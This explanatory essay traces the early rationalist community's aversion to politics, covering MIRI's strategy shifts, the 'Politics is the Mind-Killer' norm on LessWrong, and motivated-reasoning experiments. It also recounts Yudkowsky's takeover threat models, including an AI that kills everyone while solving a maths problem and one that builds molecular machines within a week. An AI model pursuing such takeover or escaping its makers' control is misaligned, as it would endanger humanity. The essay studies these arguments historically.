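# Early rationalists' aversion to politics and to government as a remedy for AI risk

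## Who the early rationalists were and what they feared from AI

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people who gathered around two blogs, Overcoming Bias (from 2006) and LessWrong (from 2009), to study clear thinking. Many of them also worried about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, did more than anyone else to start both the community and this worry. In the early 2000s, some twenty years before US senators held forums on the subject, he was arguing that an AI much more capable than people could end humanity.

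From about 2000 to 2022, Yudkowsky and most of the writers around him kept away from politics. They expected little of governments and thought a small technical team would determine how the arrival of such an AI went. After 2022, several of them turned to law and lobbying. The "delay claim" is that their earlier attitudes made advocacy on AI risk start later than it otherwise would have.

### From the Extropians to LessWrong

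The community grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In 1988 the philosopher Max More and a friend printed fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*, and an email list followed in 1991. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) wrote critically about the readers, who called themselves Extropians and wanted every kind of technology as fast as possible. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer engineer Wei Dai among the list's notable members. All four later wrote about AI risk. In *A double feature on the Extropians*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) was surprised by how much of the modern argument about AI and human extinction the list had already covered in 1996.

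Yudkowsky then started his own mailing list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), on superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000. In July 2000, he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

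According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky, who founded SL4, was frustrated by its members' reasoning. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence), then withdrew to work on AI safety directly. When that went too slowly, he decided to teach the reasoning skills that such research needs, hoping to find and train more researchers. He and Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Early in 2009 his posts there became the founding texts of LessWrong. The LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* records that some of LessWrong's first users came from SL4.

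This origin matters for the delay claim because someone who builds a community to train researchers has little reason to address voters or officials, whatever he thinks of them. MIRI (2024) later described its own past outreach similarly, saying it had spoken mostly to technical audiences, people who might do relevant technical work.

### What they feared

Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky thought superintelligence could follow quickly once AI reached roughly human ability. He reasoned in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) that an AI could improve its own design and add computing hardware, and that transistors run much faster than neurons. Each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next one. Rationalists call this runaway self-improvement an intelligence explosion or, in slang, "foom."

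Hanson disagreed, and debated the point with Yudkowsky at length. The economist Bryan Caplan thought Hanson had won. In a reply to Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016), Caplan wrote that he saw no reason to find very rapid gains plausible, and that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. The dispute matters for politics because legislators could watch and respond to AI that improved over decades in the hands of many firms, but not to AI that escaped control within weeks.

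In 2000 Yudkowsky believed that great intelligence brought goodness with it, in which case speed would be no threat. He later came to think this was completely wrong. An AI can be excellent at reaching a goal that is worthless or deadly. In one scenario that *Creating Friendly AI* took from sceptics, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and the AI, without malice, turns the solar system into computing hardware for the job, killing everyone. Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful about this case in 2001, since an AI that fully understood how people judge such things might not need crude safeguards. He was much grimmer in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), where he wrote that no English sentence such as "make people happy" could capture the right values and that a single misstep could be fatal.

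Rationalists now call this problem alignment, meaning the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. The early texts call it "Friendly AI". In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met three sceptical outsiders, and Yudkowsky explained why he did not trust testing to solve the problem. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript. Yudkowsky accepted that if an AI behaved well in all of ten thousand simulated runs, that would be good evidence about the next run, provided that the next run came from the same distribution. But an AI that had become superintelligent, or had started to rewrite itself, would be operating under conditions that no trial had covered, so it might not keep behaving well. He concluded that builders had to design for safety from the first line of code.

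Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, doubted this. He thought that the more technical research was done, the later developers could add safety. Building it in from the start would need the least research, he said, but much more outreach, presumably because someone would have to win over the developers before they began. Yudkowsky told the group he had never had much hope of persuading a future project on the verge of destroying the world to use a set of results to make its AI safe. He planned to gather people who would do the research themselves.

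### MIRI's aims from 2000 to 2020

MIRI has changed its purpose several times. By its own account, its goal in 2000 was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, though it later came to fear such AI. MIRI dates its turn to alignment to around 2003. That date is approximate, since Yudkowsky had published a near-book-length treatment of Friendly AI in June 2001, but 2003 fits a change in his plans. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled having to stop, a few years earlier, and admit that he did not yet know how to build such a machine.

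From about 2006 to 2012 MIRI mainly built communities, including the rationalists, and ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it gave up most of this work. Another organisation took over the conference, a new body took over the rationality training, and MIRI kept only research, with an emphasis on mathematics. MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for cutting its public outreach: more of it might achieve little, and groups at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige, were taking it up. MIRI also had practical reasons for choosing mathematics over strategic research (the study of how AI might develop and what could usefully be done about it). Few people could do strategic work well, whereas a mathematician could work on a precisely stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's beliefs. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, for example, commented on one draft result within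 hours. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) kept this focus and left most outreach and strategy to others, chiefly Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.

Those reasons concern how a small charity divided up work with its allies. None of them involves government, so they count against reading the 2013 retreat as a political gesture.

The leaders also differed over whether the mathematics should lead to MIRI building an AI itself. Muehlhauser explained in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that he and Yudkowsky had compromised that year on the wording of MIRI's mission. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, advise "researchers, leaders and laypeople around the world" and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human AI with humane goals. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a group much like it, building the AI, while Muehlhauser hoped MIRI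 would never have to.

In 2017 MIRI moved to a more engineering-heavy programme, much of it unpublished, to find new foundations for AI that people could align. These foundations would not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of numerical weights by which developers train modern neural networks. The programme was small compared with the industry MIRI hoped to steer. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in 2020, and had received $4.38 million that year from one funder, Open Philanthropy. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published in December 2020, its executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the cause was the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject. MIRI then listed three possible ways forward, which all concerned new or revived approaches to aligning AI and did not mention governments.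 MIRI did not make policy its top priority until 2023.

### The libertarian background

In *True Rejection* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Yudkowsky called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian". He based this on a factual belief that about nine times in ten, somebody botches a bright idea for government action or it has side effects nobody foresaw, and that most of the time it does more harm than good. He said he would give up the position in a world of honest politicians and caring officials, where policies achieved their stated goals. The essay is about human nature rather than AI, but it does say that the thought of existing governments re-engineering human brains made him want to run away screaming. Goertzel, who had corresponded with Yudkowsky, reported a more personal source for his views. As a gifted and unhappy child, Yudkowsky had found that loving, well-meaning parents could do real damage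 through lack of understanding, and he thought governments did the same to citizens.

Goertzel wrote that the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all of the state. But when Bostrom wrote in 1997 that extropianism included a belief in something like anarcho-capitalism (markets without a state), More replied that libertarianism had never been a defining idea in the movement's principles. Bostrom apologised for the mistake in *History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (1997). Both descriptions can be accurate, since most members could have been libertarians without the movement requiring it. Other transhumanists were social or liberal democrats, as James Hughes described in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. This background makes distrust of government among early rationalists unsurprising, but it cannot show that any particular person's plan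 for AI followed from it.

### Three attitudes and four activities

The early rationalists' aversion to politics involved three separate attitudes, which critics tend to treat as one, and each needs its own argument.

LessWrong's users mostly kept current party politics out of their discussions. This rule of conversation, called the mind-killer norm, takes its name from an essay that Yudkowsky published in 2007. It concerns how groups reason, and a person can follow it while believing that laws work very well. Distrust of government, by contrast, is a belief about what officials can achieve. The expectation that a small team will decide the outcome is a forecast about technology. It depends heavily on the intelligence explosion, because if the first AI past some threshold determines the outcome for everyone, then so do the few people who build it.

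Yudkowsky held all three views, and in 2013 he combined two of them. He told Steinhardt and the other sceptics that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". Others held one view without the rest. In *Who I Am, Why I'm Here*, a libertarian writer and LessWrong reader agreed that politics is the mind-killer and added, with some discomfort, that politics was also his job. Caplan, also a libertarian, had as low an opinion of government as Yudkowsky but rejected the rapid gains in ability on which the small-team forecast depends. Wei Dai shared the fear of AI, and in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) he recalled arguing since 2004 that MIRI should publicise the danger instead of trying to build a safe AI itself. In *AI Risk and Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) invited readers to discuss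 strategy. A commenter from FHI who was about as worried as MIRI's staff responded by recommending that military development of AI be favoured over commercial development, and wanted help in reaching policy makers.

"Politics" covers several different activities as well, and the delay claim has to be judged separately for each.

- **Policy research** is the study of which rules might work. It needs a few able people and no public support. How to deal with governments was one of the questions on Muehlhauser's list in 2012, and MIRI planned for one of its researchers, Carl Shulman, to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategic research. Anyone who says that rationalist attitudes delayed this kind of work has to reckon with the fact that some of it was under way.
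- **Policy advice** means informing officials on request. MIRI's mission allowed for it from 2013. But an adviser needs somebody to ask, so a lack of advice may reflect the officials' indifference as much as the researchers' reluctance.
- **Advocacy** means pressing for particular rules, in public or by lobbying. Nobody has to wait for an invitation, which leaves more room for attitudes to make a difference.
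- **Electoral politics** means backing candidates. US tax law forbids this to charities with MIRI's status, known as 501(c)(3), and limits how much they may lobby. MIRI already had that status in 2001, so its absence from election campaigns tells us nothing about its opinions. The law left its staff and donors free to support candidates as private citizens, or to set up another kind of organisation that could.

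## "Politics is the mind-killer": what the essay said and what readers made of it

The mind-killer norm began as writing advice. Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer* on Overcoming Bias on 18 February 2007, when the blog was three months old, and addressed it to people who wanted to explain science or clear thinking. The title adapts a line from the novel *Dune*, "fear is the mind-killer". Over the following years, LessWrong users turned the advice into a general custom of avoiding politics, then argued about whether the custom was good.

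### What Yudkowsky argued

Yudkowsky began by arguing that in the groups in which humans evolved, politics affected who lived, who found mates and who had allies, so being on the wrong side of an argument could be fatal. He thought people who argue about the minimum wage today still have the instincts that suited those stakes. He called this evolutionary explanation obvious and cited no research for it. His advice does not depend on it, because if people reason badly about politics, writers have reason to avoid political examples whatever the cause.

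He then compared political arguments to soldiers. Once people know which side they are on, they feel obliged to defend every argument for it and attack every argument for the other side, because conceding a point would be like stabbing their own troops in the back. Scientists who weigh evidence fairly in their work can stop doing so as soon as an issue has party positions. Yudkowsky called the parties Blue and Green, which let him discuss partisanship without naming real ones. The names come from the rioting sports fans of the Roman Empire, who also appear in *A Fable of Science and Politics*.

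Yudkowsky's main example was a standard puzzle from AI research on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. All Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Was Nixon a pacifist? The puzzle is about what a reasoner should conclude when two general rules conflict, so any two conflicting rules would have worked. Yudkowsky thought this pair would stir up readers' political feelings, distract them from the logic and perhaps make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He guessed that whoever chose it couldn't resist a dig at the other side.

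So Yudkowsky advised writers to avoid contemporary politics when making a point about science or rationality. If the point was inherently political, they could use Louis XVI and the French Revolution, about which few readers still have strong feelings. Writers whose topic was a current dispute, such as an attempt to ban evolution from school curricula, should "go ahead and talk about it" without blaming the whole Republican Party. He added that it did not matter whether the party was at fault, because some readers would be Republicans who blamed a few rogues, and an attack on their party would alienate them.

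This advice leaves a lot of room for politics. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not saying "we should be apolitical" (the original version had "Overcoming Bias" instead of "we"). He called politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality". He objected to using it to learn or discuss rationality, "unless all the discussants are already rational". He did not discuss voting, legislation or lobbying in the essay.

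A month later, on 15 March 2007, he wrote about regulation directly in *Blue or Green on Regulation?* Greg Burch, complaining about badly designed sport-utility vehicles, had said that people should have a right to be stupid and that the market would then supply as much stupidity as they would buy. Yudkowsky admired the remark because Burch had admitted a drawback of a freedom he supported. He thought it better to estimate how much regulation each case needed than to treat the remark as a point for the other side and favour regulation in general.

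Yudkowsky said he was neither Blue nor Green. "I consider myself neither", he wrote, in a passage that the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 4* (2011) reprints. He asked readers to imagine that both sides' complaints were mostly true. The free market would crush many people who did not deserve it, and regulators would be fallible, have poor incentives and do damage with crude rules. Anyone who accepted both complaints would face a big problem with no easy fix, and Yudkowsky hinted that this was the real situation.

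Other passages in the same collection apply this way of thinking to particular decisions, which means that Yudkowsky was teaching readers how to evaluate a policy soon after warning them about politics. One nuclear reactor design may be more likely to melt down than another but produce less waste, and a person deciding whether to build it has to estimate the two separately. If a shop sells sulphuric acid and a customer dies from it, an honest defender of the shop has to say that the customer did not deserve to die and that the shop should stay open anyway, because somebody has counted the costs and benefits. Yudkowsky could not imagine a politician saying this, but he hoped economists with some influence over policy could at least think it.

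At least one reader used the lesson as Yudkowsky intended. When LessWrong's users reread *Blue or Green on Regulation?* together some years later, this reader's first thought was that any regulation was bound to make things worse. The reader then noticed that their real objection was a moral one about the use of force. Another user warned that finding better arguments for an unchanged conclusion does not make a person rational. The whole exchange was about regulation, and nobody in it lost their temper.

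### From writing advice to a general custom

The advice changed mainly because people passed on the title without the essay. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, described this in a January 2021 post, *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*. By Raemon's count, the essay makes four claims: that politics is the mind-killer, and that writers should avoid needless political examples, use an old example to make a general point about politics, and leave out digs at the whole other side when making a point about current politics. Readers remembered the first claim and told their friends about it. Some of those friends heard only that politics was bad, and LessWrong ended up with a vague norm against discussing it at all.

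Other evidence fits this account. In one LessWrong survey, 22 per cent of respondents said they had read at most about a quarter of Yudkowsky's main essays, so a fair number of users must have picked up his ideas second-hand. People outside the community also used the slogan. A LessWrong user reported in *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com* that Gene Healy, a vice president of the libertarian Cato Institute, had used it in a 2012 newspaper column against politics as such. Healy argued that politics makes people worse, a much broader claim than Yudkowsky's.

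Yudkowsky had some part in the broadening himself. He is a named editor, along with Dixon-Luinenburg and a user called bogus, of *Politics Is The Mind-Killer*, a LessWrong wiki page that groups the essay with others. The page describes the series as being about the ways politics "damages our sanity". Someone who read only that line could easily conclude that it was safest to stay away from politics.

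By January 2012 the custom was strong enough that a user called thomblake asked for it to be relaxed. *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer* quoted the essay's last paragraph and said there had been "some unintentional creep" from the essay's purpose. It argued that a post about politics should not lose votes merely for its subject if it bore directly on rationality. Another user complained that vocal members treated democracy versus authoritarianism, feminism and the purpose of juries as off limits, along with the latest news about presidential candidates.

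The custom was never a complete ban, though. Users opened a *Politics Discussion Thread December 2012* (2012), which drew 137 comments. Its rules were to discuss issues rather than parties, and to vote for a good argument even if you had a good answer to it. These rules were closer to the 2007 essay than the general custom was.

LessWrong's moderators put the custom in writing when they relaunched the site in 2017. The *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines* listed "hot-button political issues" among the things to keep to a minimum, not among those that were off limits, such as threats and harassment. Users could still write what they liked on their personal blogs on the site. The moderators were mostly concerned about attention. They reasoned that political topics spread fast and crowd out others, that many people elsewhere already discuss them, and that the news that prompts them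 soon stops mattering. They also thought strong feelings make it harder for people to agree or to practise their skills.

To support the rule, the moderators quoted Yudkowsky's statement that politics is important but "a terrible domain in which to learn rationality". They left out his exception for people who are already rational, though this may not have changed much, since nobody is fully rational. They kept his point that politics is important, so anyone who read the rule to the end would have seen it.

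In January 2020, an election year, LessWrong's moderators announced that they might hide posts about the presidential race from the home page. Their *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* acknowledges that the essay had turned into a norm "a bit more expansive" than its text suggests. They gave three reasons for keeping the norm anyway. Only one of these, that political examples make it harder to discuss a general idea, came from the essay.

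The other two reasons concerned who would join the site and who would leave. A forum whose members care only about rationality might attract people who care 80 per cent about rationality and 20 per cent about politics. If these newcomers begin to talk politics, they may attract people who care 60 per cent about rationality and 40 per cent about politics, and so on until the forum becomes political. Meanwhile, members who dislike politics or fear for their reputations may leave. This argument would hold even if everyone reasoned perfectly well about politics, because it depends only on people wanting to talk about different things.

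The comments under the notice show that the custom had been informal. One participant believed there had been "basically just a ban" during the previous election. Another did not remember a hard ban, had found some election talk in the archives, and thought people had followed an unspoken rule. A third asked whether the moderators had considered making political discussion safer instead of discouraging it, and regretted not having learned more about politics earlier.

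By August 2021, LessWrong had a reading list for people who wanted to discuss politics there. Raemon (2021), in *LessWrong Political Prerequisites*, asked them to read the listed posts first and to be especially careful and charitable in those discussions. Posts about recent news would get little visibility. This was fairly permissive for a custom that many users remembered as a ban.

### Objections from inside the community, and the replies

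Defenders of the custom usually conceded that it went further than the essay but said they liked it anyway. One reader told thomblake in 2012 that the politics taboo was among the best things about LessWrong, and that a political remark would probably end in a sprawling, useless argument. Someone else reported that political discussion at LessWrong meetings in Melbourne had done more harm than good.

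The most specific argument in that debate was that if LessWrong had a thread for politics, members would learn and remember who was Blue and who was Green, and this would distort votes and replies on every other subject. One reader who agreed was grateful not to know most members' politics. Others suggested using separate pseudonyms for political threads, which would have met the objection but been less convenient.

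Rob Bensinger objected mainly to the slogan. In *Politics is hard mode*, published in July 2014, he proposed replacing it with the title phrase, which comes from video games. The new phrase presents the difficulty as a matter of degree that may differ between people. It also avoids insulting anyone, whereas telling people they are "mind-killed" is close to calling them stupid and is a poor way to calm an argument.

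Bensinger drew on complaints by Miri Mogilevsky, who had first met the phrase as a sneer in comment threads and thought more highly of the idea after reading the essay. Mogilevsky pointed out that people take sides everywhere, as psychologists had recently done over failed attempts to repeat well-known experiments, with accusations of bullying and witch-hunts. Mogilevsky also questioned the essay's advice that people should apply their rationality to politics individually. The essay made an exception for discussions among people who are all rational, but Mogilevsky objected that no group is perfectly rational, so anyone who took the exception literally would have to think about politics alone, without help from the people trying hardest to reason well.

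Another problem was deciding what counts as political. Bensinger noted that people tend to see the status quo as neutral and objections to it as political. In 2013 a LessWrong user had shared anonymous stories from women, some of whom had felt unsafe or under attack. If a group bans such stories because they touch on gender, its members cannot easily discuss whether their meetings drive women away. A rule meant to keep out partisanship may then favour people who are content with the status quo.

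In a brief reply to Mogilevsky, Yudkowsky said he had not meant problems that a local group could deal with itself, and that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have expressed his meaning better than "politics". He was also suspicious of anyone who claimed that conventional national politics was the most important thing to discuss, because one person can rarely change the course of a large country. This reason has little to do with bad thinking. Hanson had similarly compared policy disputes to a tug-of-war, where one more person on either end of the rope changes almost nothing, and had advised people to pull the rope sideways, towards changes that neither team resists.

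Hanson's advice is about where effort does the most good. It is a good reason not to write yet another blog post about abortion, but a much weaker reason to avoid a neglected question on which people have not yet taken sides. Regulation of advanced AI was such a question for most of the period from 2000 to 2022, so his advice was, if anything, a reason to work on it.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, preferred the old slogan. He wrote that driving with your eyes closed is also hard mode, and that people who hear that something is hard tend to respond "Bring it on!" A driver who hits a tree at least learns of the mistake, but someone whose judgement is ruined by politics may never notice and may go on thinking that everyone else is wrong.

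Alexander also reported readership figures for Slate Star Codex in 2014. Posts about charity and statistics had the fewest readers, and posts about rationality and transhumanism had only slightly more. The median post on race and gender had about 8,000 page views. The median for posts he had tagged as things he would regret writing was about 16,000, roughly five times the median for rationality posts. These numbers support the moderators' worry that politics crowds out other subjects, but they don't measure whether readers of the political posts reasoned worse than readers of the others.

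*Has "politics is the mind-killer" been a mind-killer?* (2019) made the complaint more personal. Its author wanted to work on policy, had, or could expect to have, some influence over it in one or more fields, and thought this would have happened sooner without the norm. The author also wondered whether other capable people had developed the same "knee-jerk reaction", but this was only a guess, and the account is one person's recollection.

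Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made a similar argument about the whole community in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, published in June 2021. Critch worried that people in and around LessWrong neglected situations in which many AI systems serve many people with conflicting interests, and suspected that an aversion to politics was one cause. Critch counted 32 LessWrong posts with scores of at least 32 that cited the 2007 essay, which made the essay one of the most heavily cited on the site.

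Critch suspected that the essay had contributed indirectly to the aversion, but did not accuse Yudkowsky of recommending it, and quoted his denial that people should be apolitical. Readers who learn that people "go funny in the head" over politics may doubt that they would do any better, and so avoid it. Without practice in thinking or talking about politics, they become worse at it, and in time the community attracts people who already dislike the subject. Critch labelled this part of the post observation and speculation, and supported it with personal experience, including that of at least five respected acquaintances who found it hard to think about topics on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them.

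Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that Critch had run two activities together. One is thinking about conflict and how it affects everyone's chances of getting what they want. The other is trying to shift power from some people to others. Christiano thought that rationalists did much of the first and little of the second, and that people used the slogan mostly against doing politics, seldom against thinking about it. As a rough estimate, fewer than 2 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine learning conference, concerned situations with several AIs, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of the work done by rationalists and effective altruists. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many rationalists are among them.)

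Critch accepted that the community did better than the average AI researcher, but thought this was the wrong comparison because the people who will shape the future are those most skilled at moving power around. Rationalists tended to look down on such skills. Critch suggested that many were afraid of manipulation and saw attempts to shift power as manipulation, so they came to avoid the whole subject, including the part that only requires thinking.

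Christiano's estimates are rough, but they make it hard to believe that the slogan stopped rationalists from thinking about conflict between AIs. On the second activity, the two agreed that rationalists did little to shift power. But Christiano deliberately chose to look for outcomes that benefit everyone, which suggests that an aversion to politics is not the only possible explanation.

### Do people reason worse about politics?

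Everyone in these debates took Yudkowsky's psychological premise more or less for granted. Alexander stated a strong version of it in *The Psychopolitics Of Trauma*, writing that very smart people lose basic reasoning abilities when the subject changes to politics, and that formal experiments have demonstrated this. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters, Dawson and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment of this kind.

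They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers, and then a small table of invented results. Some participants saw a table about a skin cream and whether patients' rashes got better or worse. Others saw one about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public, and whether crime had gone up or down. The four numbers were the same every time. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, which reversed the correct answer. One version of the handgun table looked like this:

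| | Crime went down | Crime went up |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

In this table, the cities with a ban did worse. Crime fell in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban, or about 75 per cent, and in 107 of the 128 without one, or about 84 per cent. At first sight the ban seems to have worked, because 223 is far more than the 75 cities where crime rose despite a ban, and more than the 107 where it fell without one. But many more cities had the ban, so the fair comparison is between proportions. With the headings swapped, crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with a ban and 84 per cent of those without, so the ban appeared to help.

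Fifty-nine per cent of participants got the task wrong. When the table was about skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better whichever result it showed, and their politics made little difference. When it was about a handgun ban, politics mattered a great deal. Liberal Democrats were more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban had reduced crime, and conservative Republicans when it showed the opposite. People whose side the correct answer favoured were more likely to find it than people whose side it went against, by 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy and 45 points among those with high numeracy.

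Kahan and colleagues explained the larger gap by whether people check their first answer, which is the wrong one. A numerate person who likes that answer has no reason to check it, while one who dislikes it does the division and finds the mistake. People who cannot do the division keep their first answer either way. If this is right, politics is more dangerous for a forum full of clever people than for an ordinary one, which would be a good argument for LessWrong's custom.

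Later studies have not supported that part of the result. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson, Koppel and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment using a method of analysis they had committed to in advance, so that they could not choose one afterwards that gave a striking answer. They did not find that the partisan gap grew with numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reported a similar result in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. The original difference between 25 and 45 points had a wide margin of error, so these results are not very surprising.

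Kahan's participants could also have produced the gap without any wish to protect their side, because Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs about guns. Someone who has read for years that handgun bans reduce crime will be suspicious of a table that seems to show the reverse and will check it more carefully. People treat surprising results on other subjects the same way, often rightly.

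Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) tried to separate the two explanations in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. In three studies they asked people what they already believed about the facts and adjusted for the answers. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but it did not affect more sophisticated reasoners more strongly. The influence of people's earlier factual beliefs did grow with sophistication, fairly consistently. The adjustment is imperfect, since some of those beliefs may themselves have come from partisanship.

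People do seem to judge evidence partly by whose side it helps, so the premise holds in a modest form. The evidence does not support Alexander's stronger claim about very smart people, and it does not suggest that LessWrong's users would be either unusually vulnerable to this bias or immune to it.

The experiments also fit Yudkowsky's advice less well than they first appear to. He thought people could apply rationality to politics individually and that the trouble came when they discussed it. Kahan's participants each read a table alone, with nobody to impress, and still made partisan mistakes. Someone from the other party might have pointed out the error. The studies did not test whether such a conversation would go well, but they give some support to Mogilevsky's complaint about having to think alone.

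### An insult, a bill and a lobbyist

Suppose a LessWrong user writes a post explaining why competing AI companies might spend too little on safety, and adds that this is the kind of mess Republicans always make. All of the essay's reasons count against the last remark. It is irrelevant to the post's argument and will start a different one, with readers defending or attacking a party. It would also make Republicans who might have worked on the problem feel unwelcome. Moderators who worry about who joins and who leaves would object too. Nobody in the debates from 2012 to 2021 defended remarks like this.

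If a post is about a bill that would require AI companies to test their most capable models before release, the topic is legitimately political, as the teaching of evolution was in Yudkowsky's own example, and his advice was to go ahead. *Blue or Green on Regulation?* supplies a method. The writer should estimate how much danger the tests would catch, separately estimate what they would cost and how badly officials might run them, and expect to find both benefits and drawbacks. In 2012, one reader who defended the taboo gave pending legislation on AI research as an example of a political topic that LessWrong could discuss if it really needed to.

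The moderators' rules are slightly more restrictive. The moderators would treat a post about this week's committee vote as news and give it less prominence. A post about whether testing requirements work would do better, since the 2017 guidelines favour consequential, neglected topics. The EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, has a clearer rule. Its front page is open to posts about policies directly connected to the movement's main causes, such as a campaign to increase Canadian development aid.

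The danger is also smaller for a bill of this kind, at least at first. Americans had known their party's position on handguns for decades, but most had no party position on AI testing to defend, so the partisan effect found in the experiments should be weaker. That would change if the parties took opposite sides, which is a reason to have the discussion early.

"Politics is the Mind-Killer" gives advice to people who are teaching or learning rationality, so it doesn't cover a forum member who goes to lobby a legislator for a bill. A community could keep party politics off its website entirely while its members spent their working days talking to officials.

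The remark about soldiers does apply to lobbyists, perhaps more than to anyone. Two readers discussed this under thomblake's post in 2012. One imagined an ancient city whose citizens were wondering whether some birds were an omen that Jupiter no longer wanted heretics thrown to the lions. Someone who wants to save the heretics could explain that birds carry no messages from the gods, but it would be more effective to nod and say that eagles are known to bring the most urgent omens. In politics, a person can therefore have good reason to leave an ally's bad argument unchallenged. The other reader answered that this was the danger, because people who defend a false claim for the sake of a coalition may end up believing it.

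A lobbyist for the AI bill would face the same temptation whenever a supporter exaggerated the danger or an opponent made a fair point about cost. To guard against it, one group could evaluate the bill and publish its weaknesses while another promotes it. Yudkowsky's reasons support such precautions, but they are not an argument against lobbying. Anyone who refused to lobby on principle would need another reason, such as distrust of government or the expectation that a small team would decide the outcome.

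## Why a small technical team was expected to decide the outcome

One reason Yudkowsky stayed out of politics was that he expected one AI to pull ahead of the others so fast that its builders would settle humanity's future before a political movement could win anything. This reason had nothing to do with how people argue. He made the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which he drafted shortly before Overcoming Bias began (Yudkowsky, 2006) and published as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an Oxford University Press book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Muehlhauser later listed the chapter among the core readings for *AI Risk and Opportunity*, his series on strategy, which included "forming a Friendly AI team" among its options.

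### The argument of the 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing a risk according to how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so one defector or small group can ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the states in the United Nations. A local strategy needs enough talent, determination and money in one place to do a particular job.

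Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were unworkable. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes work, if their supporters have decades to build a movement, make it a force in public policy and defeat the opposition. They also need luck and a public already willing to listen. He warned that history books mostly describe the movements that had an effect, and that far more had none. He advised people against attempting such a campaign unless they would devote their whole lives to it, and said that even one whole life would not be enough. He considered local strategies usually more plausible. He acknowledged that raising $100 million is hard and that changing global politics is possible, but judged raising the money "vastly easier".

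The easier plan also has to work, and whether it does depends on what AI turns out to be like. Yudkowsky thought politics could work if no early AI could cause a catastrophe by itself and if a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few hostile ones. He compared this to the world before nuclear and biological weapons, in which a criminal could do damage but could not end civilisation. Under those conditions, legislators could require researchers to report how they meant to keep their AIs Friendly, or penalise researchers whose AIs did harm. These measures might be enough even though some AIs would still go wrong, as long as most did not.

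He instead expected what he called a first-mover effect, in which the first AI past some threshold of ability settles the outcome for everyone. This requires that the first AI be able to wipe out humanity if it is hostile, and to stop any later AI from doing so if it is Friendly.

One possible threshold is the start of an intelligence explosion. The idea is older than MIRI. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

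Another threshold is fast control over the physical world. An AI that thinks quickly gains little if it has to wait for people to build factories. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI works out how proteins fold, gets hold of custom-made proteins and uses them to build molecular machines, which then build better machines. He imagined this might take about a week. An AI running a million times faster than a human brain would have the equivalent of about 19,500 years to think in that week. He said he had made the scenario up, and that somebody with that long to think might find a better way.

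He cited the human species as evidence that a small lead could matter so much. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, but humans ended up with all the technology because they crossed a few mental thresholds slightly earlier.

If AI works like this, a law that most researchers obey will not help, because a single project outside the law may cross the threshold first. A local strategy, in which one team builds Friendly AI, could work, since somebody has to get it right only once. But that team has to succeed on its first try, before anyone less careful finishes.

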